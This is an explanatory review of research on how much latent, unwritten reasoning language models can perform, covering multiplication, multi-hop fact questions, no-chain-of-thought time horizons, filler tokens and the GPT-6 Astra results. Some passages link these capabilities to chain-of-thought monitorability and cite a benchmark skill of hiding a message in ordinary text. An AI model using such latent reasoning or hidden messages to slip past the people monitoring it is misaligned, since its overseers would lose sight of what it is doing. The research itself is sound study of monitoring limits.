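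Neither theory predicts the length at which ordinary training should start to fail. The general globality conjecture is also unproved, and it doesn't cover models already trained on large amounts of text. The two theories also give different results for parity. The number of 1s in a string determines its parity, and the globality degree allows for such counts, so the conjecture classes the task as learnable. The sensitivity theory classes it as hard, which better fits the failure of Altabaa and colleagues' network on parity. If the network has to find the parity of an unknown selection of positions, the total count doesn't help, and globality predicts failure as the selection grows.

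A network can also learn the steps and still not use them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes networks trained on multiplication problems, only a small share of which included written steps. When that share was 10% or 25% and the network always chose the most likely next token, accuracy stayed close to zero until the next stage of training. That stage, reinforcement learning, raised it to 100%. Before reinforcement learning, when the network instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, its accuracy in some runs jumped to about the share of examples with steps. It had probably learned to multiply when it wrote the steps, but it usually skipped them and guessed.

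### Recent models without written steps

By July 2026, several large models could multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the same 1,000 problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt and reasoning turned off. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct |
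|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% |

Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking models by such figures, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6%. For most models, they wrote the start of the answer to keep the model from reasoning in the text first, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't allow this.

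Even so, GPT-5.5 scored far higher than GPT-4, which got 4% in the tests by Deng and colleagues. Extra depth probably explains little of the difference. Pachocki's factor of two relative to GPT-4 may well apply to GPT-5.5 too, and two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication. Better training is the more likely reason, perhaps together with greater width.

Small models still do badly at multi-digit multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with up to about 3 billion parameters on 16,991 problems, allowing at most ten tokens for each answer. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, solved 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems, 2.6% of three-by-three problems and 0.8% of three-by-four problems. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of the three-by-three problems. For nearly all sizes, accuracy was highest on problems without carries and fell as the number of carries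 rose.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by 1.1% on average. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of its wrong digits were off by exactly one, as they would be after a mistake with a carry. In the tens column, 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the right digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 47 × 86, which is 4,042, a wrong tens digit would more likely be a 2 or a 6 than a 3 or a 5.

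Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is even or odd) more reliably than the digit itself. That would fit the separate pentagons for even and odd digits in the network Bai and colleagues examined. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama, so it isn't a general feature of how transformers fail at multiplication. It is also a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved more problems than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% against 56.4%), although only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits had the correct parity.

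## Two-hop questions answered without written reasoning

In a two-hop question, a person has to look up one fact to know which second fact to look up. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call the unstated intermediate answer, 86, the bridge entity.

Naming the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death requires two lookups, first the age (86) and then the element (radon). The lookups have to happen in order, unless the network has memorised a direct link between Tesla and radon, whereas the many small products in a multiplication can be computed in parallel. Two-hop questions are therefore one of the smallest tests of serial computation in a single forward pass. Language models that answer immediately often get them wrong, even when they can recall each fact separately.

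### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) named this failure the compositionality gap and measured it by asking models each single-hop question separately and then the combined question. The gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it got both single hops right. If a model knows both facts behind 200 questions and answers 120 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40%. They found a gap of roughly that size in the GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) notes that the gap hardly depended on a model's size.

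*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap again on newer models. The tasks included giving the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country a park is in, along with some arithmetic and translation. In Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

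Part of the gap could arise because a model that gets a fact right once may not get it right every time. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore counts only questions whose separate facts a model knows reliably. Models still get many of the combined questions wrong, and letting them write a chain of thought fixes 70% to 75% of those failures.

The gap can also look smaller than it is, because a right answer is weak evidence that a model made two hops. A model that has often read "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" close together may correctly name the spouse of the song's performer without retrieving John Lennon. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer with the logit lens, a method that translates a vector inside the network into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. When Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the lens usually showed no trace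 of the director, but when the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the opposite appeared before the translation.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduces SOCRATES, a dataset designed to exclude such cases. It leaves out questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model can answer by guessing. One remaining question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model's score is the share of combined questions it answers correctly among those where it knows both facts, which equals 100% minus the gap.

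The best models scored above 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. Both kinds of question take two lookups in the same order, so the number of serial steps can't explain the difference.

### How many layers two lookups need

Some theorists have linked these failures to a limit of the architecture. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou consider a prompt that lists n people's mothers, then n people's professions, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer must sometimes fail at this task when the lists are long enough.

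The proof turns the layer into a game with three players. Grace holds the list of mothers, Faye holds the list of professions, and Xavier holds the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so her message has to cover the whole list of professions, which takes n log<sub>2</sub> n bits if there are n possible professions. If her message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is right.

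In a transformer, Faye's message is her part of the weighted sum that attention computes. Each of the H heads contributes d numbers and one total weight, at p bits each, so the layer must sometimes fail when

H(d + 1)p < n log<sub>2</sub> n.

For a layer with the dimensions of Qwen-2.5-7B, the left-hand side is 57,792 bits, so failure is certain only for lists longer than about 4,700 entries. For randomly chosen lists of 10,000 entries, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19%.

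This bound doesn't explain why models get the Tesla question wrong, because it holds for one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down for several. The construction by Chen and colleagues needs only three layers for two dependent lookups, and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. The bound comes from the limit on how much information one layer can carry to a single position, rather than from the second hop. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to a single lookup, such as finding Einstein's birthplace in a long list, if the answer has to appear at the last token of the prompt.

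The location of the facts also differs. The theorem is about lists in the prompt, which attention can search at every layer. A model has to retrieve Tesla's age at death and the name of element 86 from its weights, and each weight belongs to a particular layer.

### Facts in layers already passed

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside models for signs of the two hops. They found fairly good evidence that models identify the bridge entity and weaker evidence that they then use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason the second hop might fail.

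"Hopping Too Late" tested six models on two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", drawn from a set of 82,020 built from the database Wikidata. For each model, the paper excluded prompts that the model could still answer with the equivalent of "Imagine" or "performer" removed. It then compared prompts that the model completed correctly with prompts that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts.

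To find out when each entity appears, they used a method called Patchscopes. It copies a vector from one layer and inserts it into a different prompt, one that leads the model to describe whatever entity the vector represents. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained information about him. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, for prompts that the models answered correctly:

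| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of the first hop | Answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

A representation of John Lennon forms at the word "Imagine" in the lower layers, information about him moves to the last word in the middle layers, and a representation of Yoko Ono then forms there. So even these models have many layers left after both hops.

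A model can fail a two-hop question if the layers that store the second fact run before it has worked out the first. Suppose a model stores the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono only in layers 5 to 8. If the prompt names Lennon, those layers can look up his wife. If the prompt instead says "the performer of Imagine", the model may not identify Lennon until layer 9, after those layers have already run. With a chain of thought, the model writes "John Lennon", and the name becomes input to the first layer, so layers 5 to 8 can use it.

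Biran and colleagues tested this by recording a vector at one layer, running the same prompt again and inserting the vector at an earlier layer in the same position. This method, called back-patching, fixed between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. In LLaMA 2 13B, it worked best at the end of the first hop when the vector came from the lower layers, around where the bridge entity appears.

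These figures assume the best choice of layers for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted as fixed if any pair produced the right answer, so some of the successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues say the method is impractical for answering questions because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

Their timing data also only partly support the explanation. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the answer was wrong and at layer 8.9 when it was right, as the explanation predicts. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer from inside the models in 33% to 65% of failed cases. The method passes the vector through more layers, which may have completed the second hop, but some models may also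 have computed the correct answer but not output it.

### Facts that a model has only just learned

Real facts make it hard to rule out memorised answers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing facts and training models on them. They wrote 693 pairs of facts in the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. The models learned all the single facts. For 450 of the pairs, they were also trained on the question that combines both facts, with and without a chain of thought, to give them a chance to learn how to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

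Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, all four did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and it was no higher than that of a random city from the test.

Layer order alone can't account for a failure this complete. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second in about half of all pairs, so accuracy should be around 50%, or possibly higher, since a model can store a fact in more than one place. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only its lower layers on the first facts and only the next group of layers on the second facts, but accuracy on combined questions stayed at chance. It also stayed at chance when training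 rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, because the model learned to do this only for the pairs it had practised on.

The results changed when the facts were easier to connect:

| Where the two facts came from | Combined questions without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate training documents | Chance |
| Two invented facts in the same training document | Above chance |
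| Two invented facts in the prompt, among ten other pairs | Above chance |
| One invented fact and one real fact from pretraining | About 20% correct |

When both facts appear in the same document, the model can take a shortcut by learning to predict the city directly from the first person's name. The last row is better evidence. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. No training text could have connected the fictional person with Scala's creator. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so its score of 20% is roughly a third of what it could have scored by combining them every time.

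Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent an entity differently when it is the answer to a question than when it is the subject of one. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the word "Hay" in the input. The internal vector that makes the model output "Hay" might therefore not trigger the second lookup. Writing the word down would solve this too, since it turns an output into an input. The researchers leave open why models can combine one invented fact with one real fact but not two invented ones.

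Seeing facts combined during pretraining seems to help models answer two-hop questions. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports that GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters learned over 90% of single facts but answered only 1% of two-hop questions correctly. When pretraining included combined facts about one population, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 71% of two-hop questions about that population, but still only 1% about a population whose facts it had never seen combined. The model also knew only 40% of the single facts about the second population, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

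*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* describes GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. With shuffles, a network can save layers by combining steps in pairs. To do the same with stored facts, it would need to have the spouse of every song's performer available before it identified the song in the question.

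### Three hops, and sums of facts

Models have improved at this since GPT-4. *Reading Between the Dots* cites experiments by Ryan Greenblatt on questions like the one about Tesla. In each, the model must first recall a number, such as an age at death or an atomic number. It must then use that number to identify a chemical element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a prize in a certain year. Three-hop questions add another step, such as recalling the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5%, and the facts in each chain are largely unrelated, so memorised shortcuts are unlikely.

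The models saw solved examples and had to answer immediately. In some tests, the prompt also included filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Progress was not steady, since Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

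Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To suppress it, the test supplied the beginning of the model's answer and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. If the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, its scores are too high. This is less likely because the model did badly on four-hop questions, which a chain of thought would have made easy, and because raising the limit of 20 tokens per answer made little difference.

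Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it had difficulty following a chain through facts stored in its weights, even though it had enough layers for several lookups. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, it solved every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75% of the four-hop ones.

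Questions that ask a model to add facts help separate the difficulty of recalling several facts from the difficulty of using them in order. To add Rosalind Franklin's age at death to the number of crusades, a model needs two facts, but it can look them up at the same time. Models did better at adding a given number of facts than at following the same number of hops. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of two-fact sums right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler. Even with six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although half of the totals were above 288.

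Changing the question to ask for the element whose atomic number equals the sum lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy from 85.7% to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 89.0% to 36.0%. Recalling an element from its atomic number is easy on its own, but the model can't do it until it has the sum, and by then it may have few layers left.

*Reading Between the Dots* found something similar inside DeepSeek V3, though the task was plain addition. The two facts appeared first, and their sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, both facts were usually still present but their sum was missing.

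Accuracy depends on more than the order of the steps, however. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 got 21% of two-fact sums right, but 61% of two-hop questions, such as which letter ends the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. A letter is easier to guess than a number, but the gap is still large, and it favours the task in which the second step depends on the first.

Filler raised these scores to 24% and 70%. Since filler adds positions but no serial steps, the model's existing layers must already have been deep enough to compute the extra correct answers. *Reading Between the Dots* shows that the network computes the same intermediate results in the same order of layers with or without filler, but with filler it spreads them over more positions. In sums, for example, the first fact appears in the early dots and the second in later ones.

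### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could answer prompts without written reasoning. Subramani made up most of the 24 prompts, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Subramani ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any prompt. Astra never did worse than Sol.

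One group of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named. If the prompt names the city, a model has to find the inventor, count the letters and find the element. The other versions describe the city in more and more roundabout ways, each of which adds a step:

| How the prompt identifies the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
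|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani concludes that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. The sample is small, and the difference between four and five hops could be due to chance. A model may also skip a hop, for example by going straight from Ulm to the capitals on the Danube. On a larger set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also finds that Astra is much better at those that need serial reasoning, including chains of lookups.

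Astra's recurrent depth could be the reason. If facts are missing from the later layers, running the same layers again gives the model another chance to retrieve them, much as back-patching did. Subramani suggests this explanation and adds that a repeated layer can pass on a whole vector instead of a single token. Recurrence would also explain how Astra could improve so much with a total depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, because two models of equal computational depth can differ greatly at multi-hop questions if only one can retrieve its stored facts twice.

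The comparison with Sol can't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the two models also differ in their training. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's results to greater general ability, not recurrence, but doubts that this explanation is sufficient. Fortune reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, in criticising The Information's story, said the company had limited how much Astra uses recurrence. Settling the question would require training two models that differ only in whether they repeat layers, and testing both on the same chains of facts.

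## How much current models can do without written reasoning

Two-hop questions test one narrow skill. Some researchers have tried to measure more broadly how much a model can do without a chain of thought. They make the model answer immediately, then work out how long people take on the questions it gets right half the time.

### Time horizons

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. These cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use, and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding a message in ordinary text. The prompts and the required answer format kept the models from reasoning in writing before answering.

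To turn scores on such different tests into one number, they used a method that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had applied to software tasks. If people need t minutes on average for a question, the fitted curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>).

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The number b determines how steeply the success rate falls as questions get longer. With a horizon of 3 minutes and b = 1, for example, a model would correctly answer 80% of 45-second questions and 20% of 12-minute questions.

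The human times assume that people have a calculator, paper and pencil, but no language model. Some benchmarks already had human times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials to get them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times.

They also used a model instead of people to measure difficulty. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and they measured the question's difficulty as the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. They left out questions that it never solved.

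| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solving time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

METR's researchers found that the time horizon of agents that could reason in writing doubled every 182 days. At that rate, a horizon would grow about 65-fold in three years, compared with almost eightfold at the slower rate for models without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated only after GPT-4. They attribute the separation to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the progress since then.

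Dropping any single model hardly changes the trend, and doubling times for separate subjects range from 246 to 387 days. The estimate is still uncertain, however. Using only the questions with measured human times gives a doubling time of 349 days, with an interval of 166 to 1,883 days. In the main analysis, which uses only tasks with short answers, the questions that take people more than half an hour come almost entirely from a single benchmark. Adding longer tasks fills this gap and slightly shortens the doubling time, but those tasks are a less strict test because a model that writes code can do some of its reasoning in the comments.

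If the median trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

### What the minutes measure

The number of serial steps in a minute of human work varies by task. A person needs about two minutes to read 500 words, which a network processes in parallel. But a person with a calculator needs only seconds for the four-digit multiplications that models long got wrong.

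Reasoning tokens don't each correspond to a serial step. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. If each token had required a full pass of new serial work, GPT-5.5 would have to be about 1,500 times as deep as o3-mini to do the same work in one pass, and nobody has suggested that it is anywhere near that deep. For the questions GPT-5.5 got right, either most of o3-mini's chain must have been explanation, checking or work that a network can do in parallel, or GPT-5.5 must have found a shortcut or remembered the answer.

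Memorization is a serious problem for tests of this kind. Greenblatt, whose work Ward and colleagues extended, found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of well-known competition problems, including those from the MATH dataset and past AIME papers, without written reasoning. Its success didn't depend on how difficult the problems were. A model that was working out the answers should do worse on harder problems, so Opus 4.5 had probably seen many of these answers in training. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own benchmarks test factual recall, and that their horizon is therefore an imperfect measure of reasoning.

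Forcing an immediate answer can also make a model look weaker than it is. Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because models trained to reason in writing rarely have to answer this way. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adds that a model may not try hard when it has to answer at once. Researchers could train models to answer directly, but a lot of such training might teach them new skills instead of revealing existing ones. Kurtulush cites an early case in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school word problems after learning to write out the steps, but only 5.2% after learning to give just the answer.

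### Filler and repeated questions in mathematics

Greenblatt collected 907 less widely known competition problems to reduce the effect of memorization. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school contests. Accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 45.2% without it.

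Greenblatt then added filler after each problem, usually the numbers from 1 to 300, or repeated the problem several times:

| What came before the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 45.2% |
| Numbers from 1 to 300 | 51.1% |
| The same numbers, described to the model as distractors | 51.1% |
| The same numbers, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Rows of dots | 50% |
| 300 words of meaningless Latin | 51% |
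| The problem five times | 51% |

The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The description of the filler made no difference, so the extra positions themselves must have helped, not just a hint to think harder. Repeating the problem may have a further advantage because, in a decoder, the first words of a problem can't draw on the question at the end, but every word in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

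Pfau and colleagues warned in 2024 that older chatbots' failure to benefit from filler might not carry over to larger models. In Greenblatt's tests, the first model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, also released in 2024. For models that could use repetition, it increased their time horizon on these problems by a factor of about 1.3. Very long filler often lowered accuracy again.

Gains were larger on a set of generated arithmetic problems. Greenblatt notes that filler might help only with arithmetic, which is part of nearly every problem in the competition set. That would fit the theory, since much of arithmetic can be done in parallel and filler adds no serial steps. Filler could then also make a problem that is serial as a whole easier, because a model that uses fewer layers for the calculations has more left for the steps that depend on earlier results.

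### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It includes new measurements of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. The highest estimate for earlier models AISI tested was about 6 minutes.

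The 6-minute figure is close to Greenblatt's result for Opus 4.5. With the question repeated five times, the model solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME contestant 3 to 4 minutes. The 40-minute figure is far above the trend. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, which would take 2.8 years at a doubling time of 373 days. Even at 246 days, the fastest doubling time that Ward and colleagues found for any subject, it would take 1.8 years.

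However, the 40 minutes isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. The institute's figure covers only mathematics and refers to strong students, while Ward and colleagues average over many subjects and people in general. A few old or well-known problems among the longest ones could also raise the 40-minute estimate a great deal, since few contest problems take a strong student that long and models have often seen those that do.

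Pachocki stated that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. If so, extra depth alone is an unlikely explanation, though recurrence may still matter.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) points to two causes of better reasoning without a written chain of thought. One is certain changes in architecture. The other is lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining on large amounts of text but before any further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

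The link with perplexity makes sense, because pretraining gives a model practice at answering without a chain of thought. At every position, the model has to predict the next token in a single pass. When a textbook gives a result without the working, a model can lower its perplexity by learning to compute the result directly. But a lower perplexity can also come from more data, more parameters or more layers, so we can't tell from the link how much of the improvement is due to depth.

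### Sorting benchmarks by complexity class

Kurtulush tried to connect such scores to the theory by assigning each benchmark to a complexity class. If the theory explains the failures, a chain of thought should help most on benchmarks in the higher classes. Kurtulush registered these predictions in May 2026, when some of the results were already available, and tested three open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B.

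| Benchmark | Content | Assigned class | Change in accuracy with a chain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | P-complete | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | P-complete | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | L | −29 to +23 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | TC0 | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | TC0 | 0 to +3 |

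The large gains in mathematics agree with earlier work. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2025) combined results from over 100 papers with its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. A chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Complexity classes don't usefully describe benchmarks, because a class applies to a problem with inputs of every length and a benchmark has a fixed list of questions. A lookup table can hold all the answers, which puts every benchmark in AC0.

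If one instead classifies the general problem that the questions come from, the result depends on how one generalises. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps of simple arithmetic. Addition and multiplication are in TC0, and so is any series of at most eight of them. The problem becomes P-complete only if the number of steps can grow without limit and later steps can reuse earlier results in any pattern.

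Kurtulush also matched each benchmark to a more specific problem from the theory, such as parity for ARC-Challenge, and had another model, Gemma 2 27B, check the labels question by question. It agreed on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of those in ARC-Challenge, most of which it classed as recall of facts. Overall agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7. Kurtulush argues that the predictions depend only on the broader classes, but those labels are unstable too. Kurtulush first put HumanEval in L, between the other two classes, but then counted it as equally deep as the mathematics benchmarks when calculating the correlation between depth and the benefit of a chain. The correlation of 0.661 therefore compares only two groups and shows little more than that a chain helps more with mathematics than with general knowledge.

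The prediction that chain of thought would lower accuracy on the TC0 benchmarks also failed. The only large drop was 28.7 points, on HumanEval with the smallest model, and Kurtulush does not explain it.

Comparing questions within a benchmark gives better evidence. Kurtulush counted the calculations in each GSM8K problem and, as a rough substitute, the equations in each MATH problem. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

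| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain | MATH, direct | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Direct answers become much less accurate as the number of steps rises, while accuracy with a written chain of thought hardly changes. The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, one of which the model solved directly, but the drop from three steps to four is based on hundreds of problems.

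Kurtulush also tested whether the models had memorised GSM8K by using a version with different names and numbers. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, but written reasoning helped all three models about as much as before. Kurtulush concludes that the architecture causes the pattern, but training could also be the cause. Longer problems have more text to interpret and more places to go wrong, and all three models had learned to write out their steps. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, so it would run out of depth on a six-step problem only if each step took more than ten layers. A model may well have learned such a wasteful method, but the limit would then come from the method rather than the architecture, since small networks have learned to track far more shuffles than they have layers.

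### Better answers at nearly the same depth

Depth has grown slowly in standard transformers. Redwood Research counts it much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, but allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. This brings the bound for Gemma 3 1B down from 4,490 steps to 1,954. For a standard transformer, the depth of one pass is roughly

layers × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> n + 17),

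where d is the number of values in each vector, n is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a prompt of 65,536 tokens, this gives 6,800 steps. Making the vectors twice as wide adds only 320.

Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters (those used for any one token). On this trend, a model twice as deep has about 14 times as many active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood Research estimates that depth will double every three to four years. In three and a half years, the time horizon that Ward and colleagues measured would grow about elevenfold.

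Some steps in such a count are less useful than others. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent open model, about 12,200 steps come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers. Redwood Research considers counting these steps a flaw in its measure, because they can't carry out any substantial reasoning. The depth of closed models such as GPT-5.5 is unknown, although Redwood Research would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep as the deepest open ones.

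The difference between elevenfold and twofold is more likely due to models learning to use their layers better, as they did with four-digit multiplication, than to added depth. If so, earlier models that failed these questions were performing well below what their depth allowed. Added depth could still matter, because a small increase can help a lot, as it does with shuffles, and nobody knows how many serial steps a three-minute question requires.

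Rising scores on a finite set of questions don't weaken the TC0 bound, and earlier low scores did little to support it. To find how many serial steps a large model's depth allows, researchers would need a task with no known shortcut and an adjustable number of steps. They would have to lengthen the task until accuracy fell, then check that more training increased that length very little while more layers increased it a lot. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with shuffles came close to this test, but used networks of at most 24 layers.

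## Questions that can only be answered by simulating every step

Simulating a cellular automaton is a task with an adjustable number of steps. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and all the cells update at once at every step. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight bits, one for each pattern, and there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. A rule's name is its eight bits read as a binary number (ConwayLife, *OCA:Rule 110*).

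The physicist Stephen Wolfram noticed about 40 years ago that some of these rules produce patterns that look random, even when they start from a single 1. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can significantly reduce the work needed to determine its behaviour, which in effect means that you have to run the system to find out what it does.

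### Work, parallel time and undecidability

People who call a process irreducible may mean any of three things:

- No method does much less total work than a simulation. This is Wolfram's claim.
- No method finishes in far fewer rounds than a simulation, even with many helpers working in parallel. This is the claim that matters for a fixed-depth network.
- No method can answer every question about the process's unlimited future, such as whether a pattern ever dies out.

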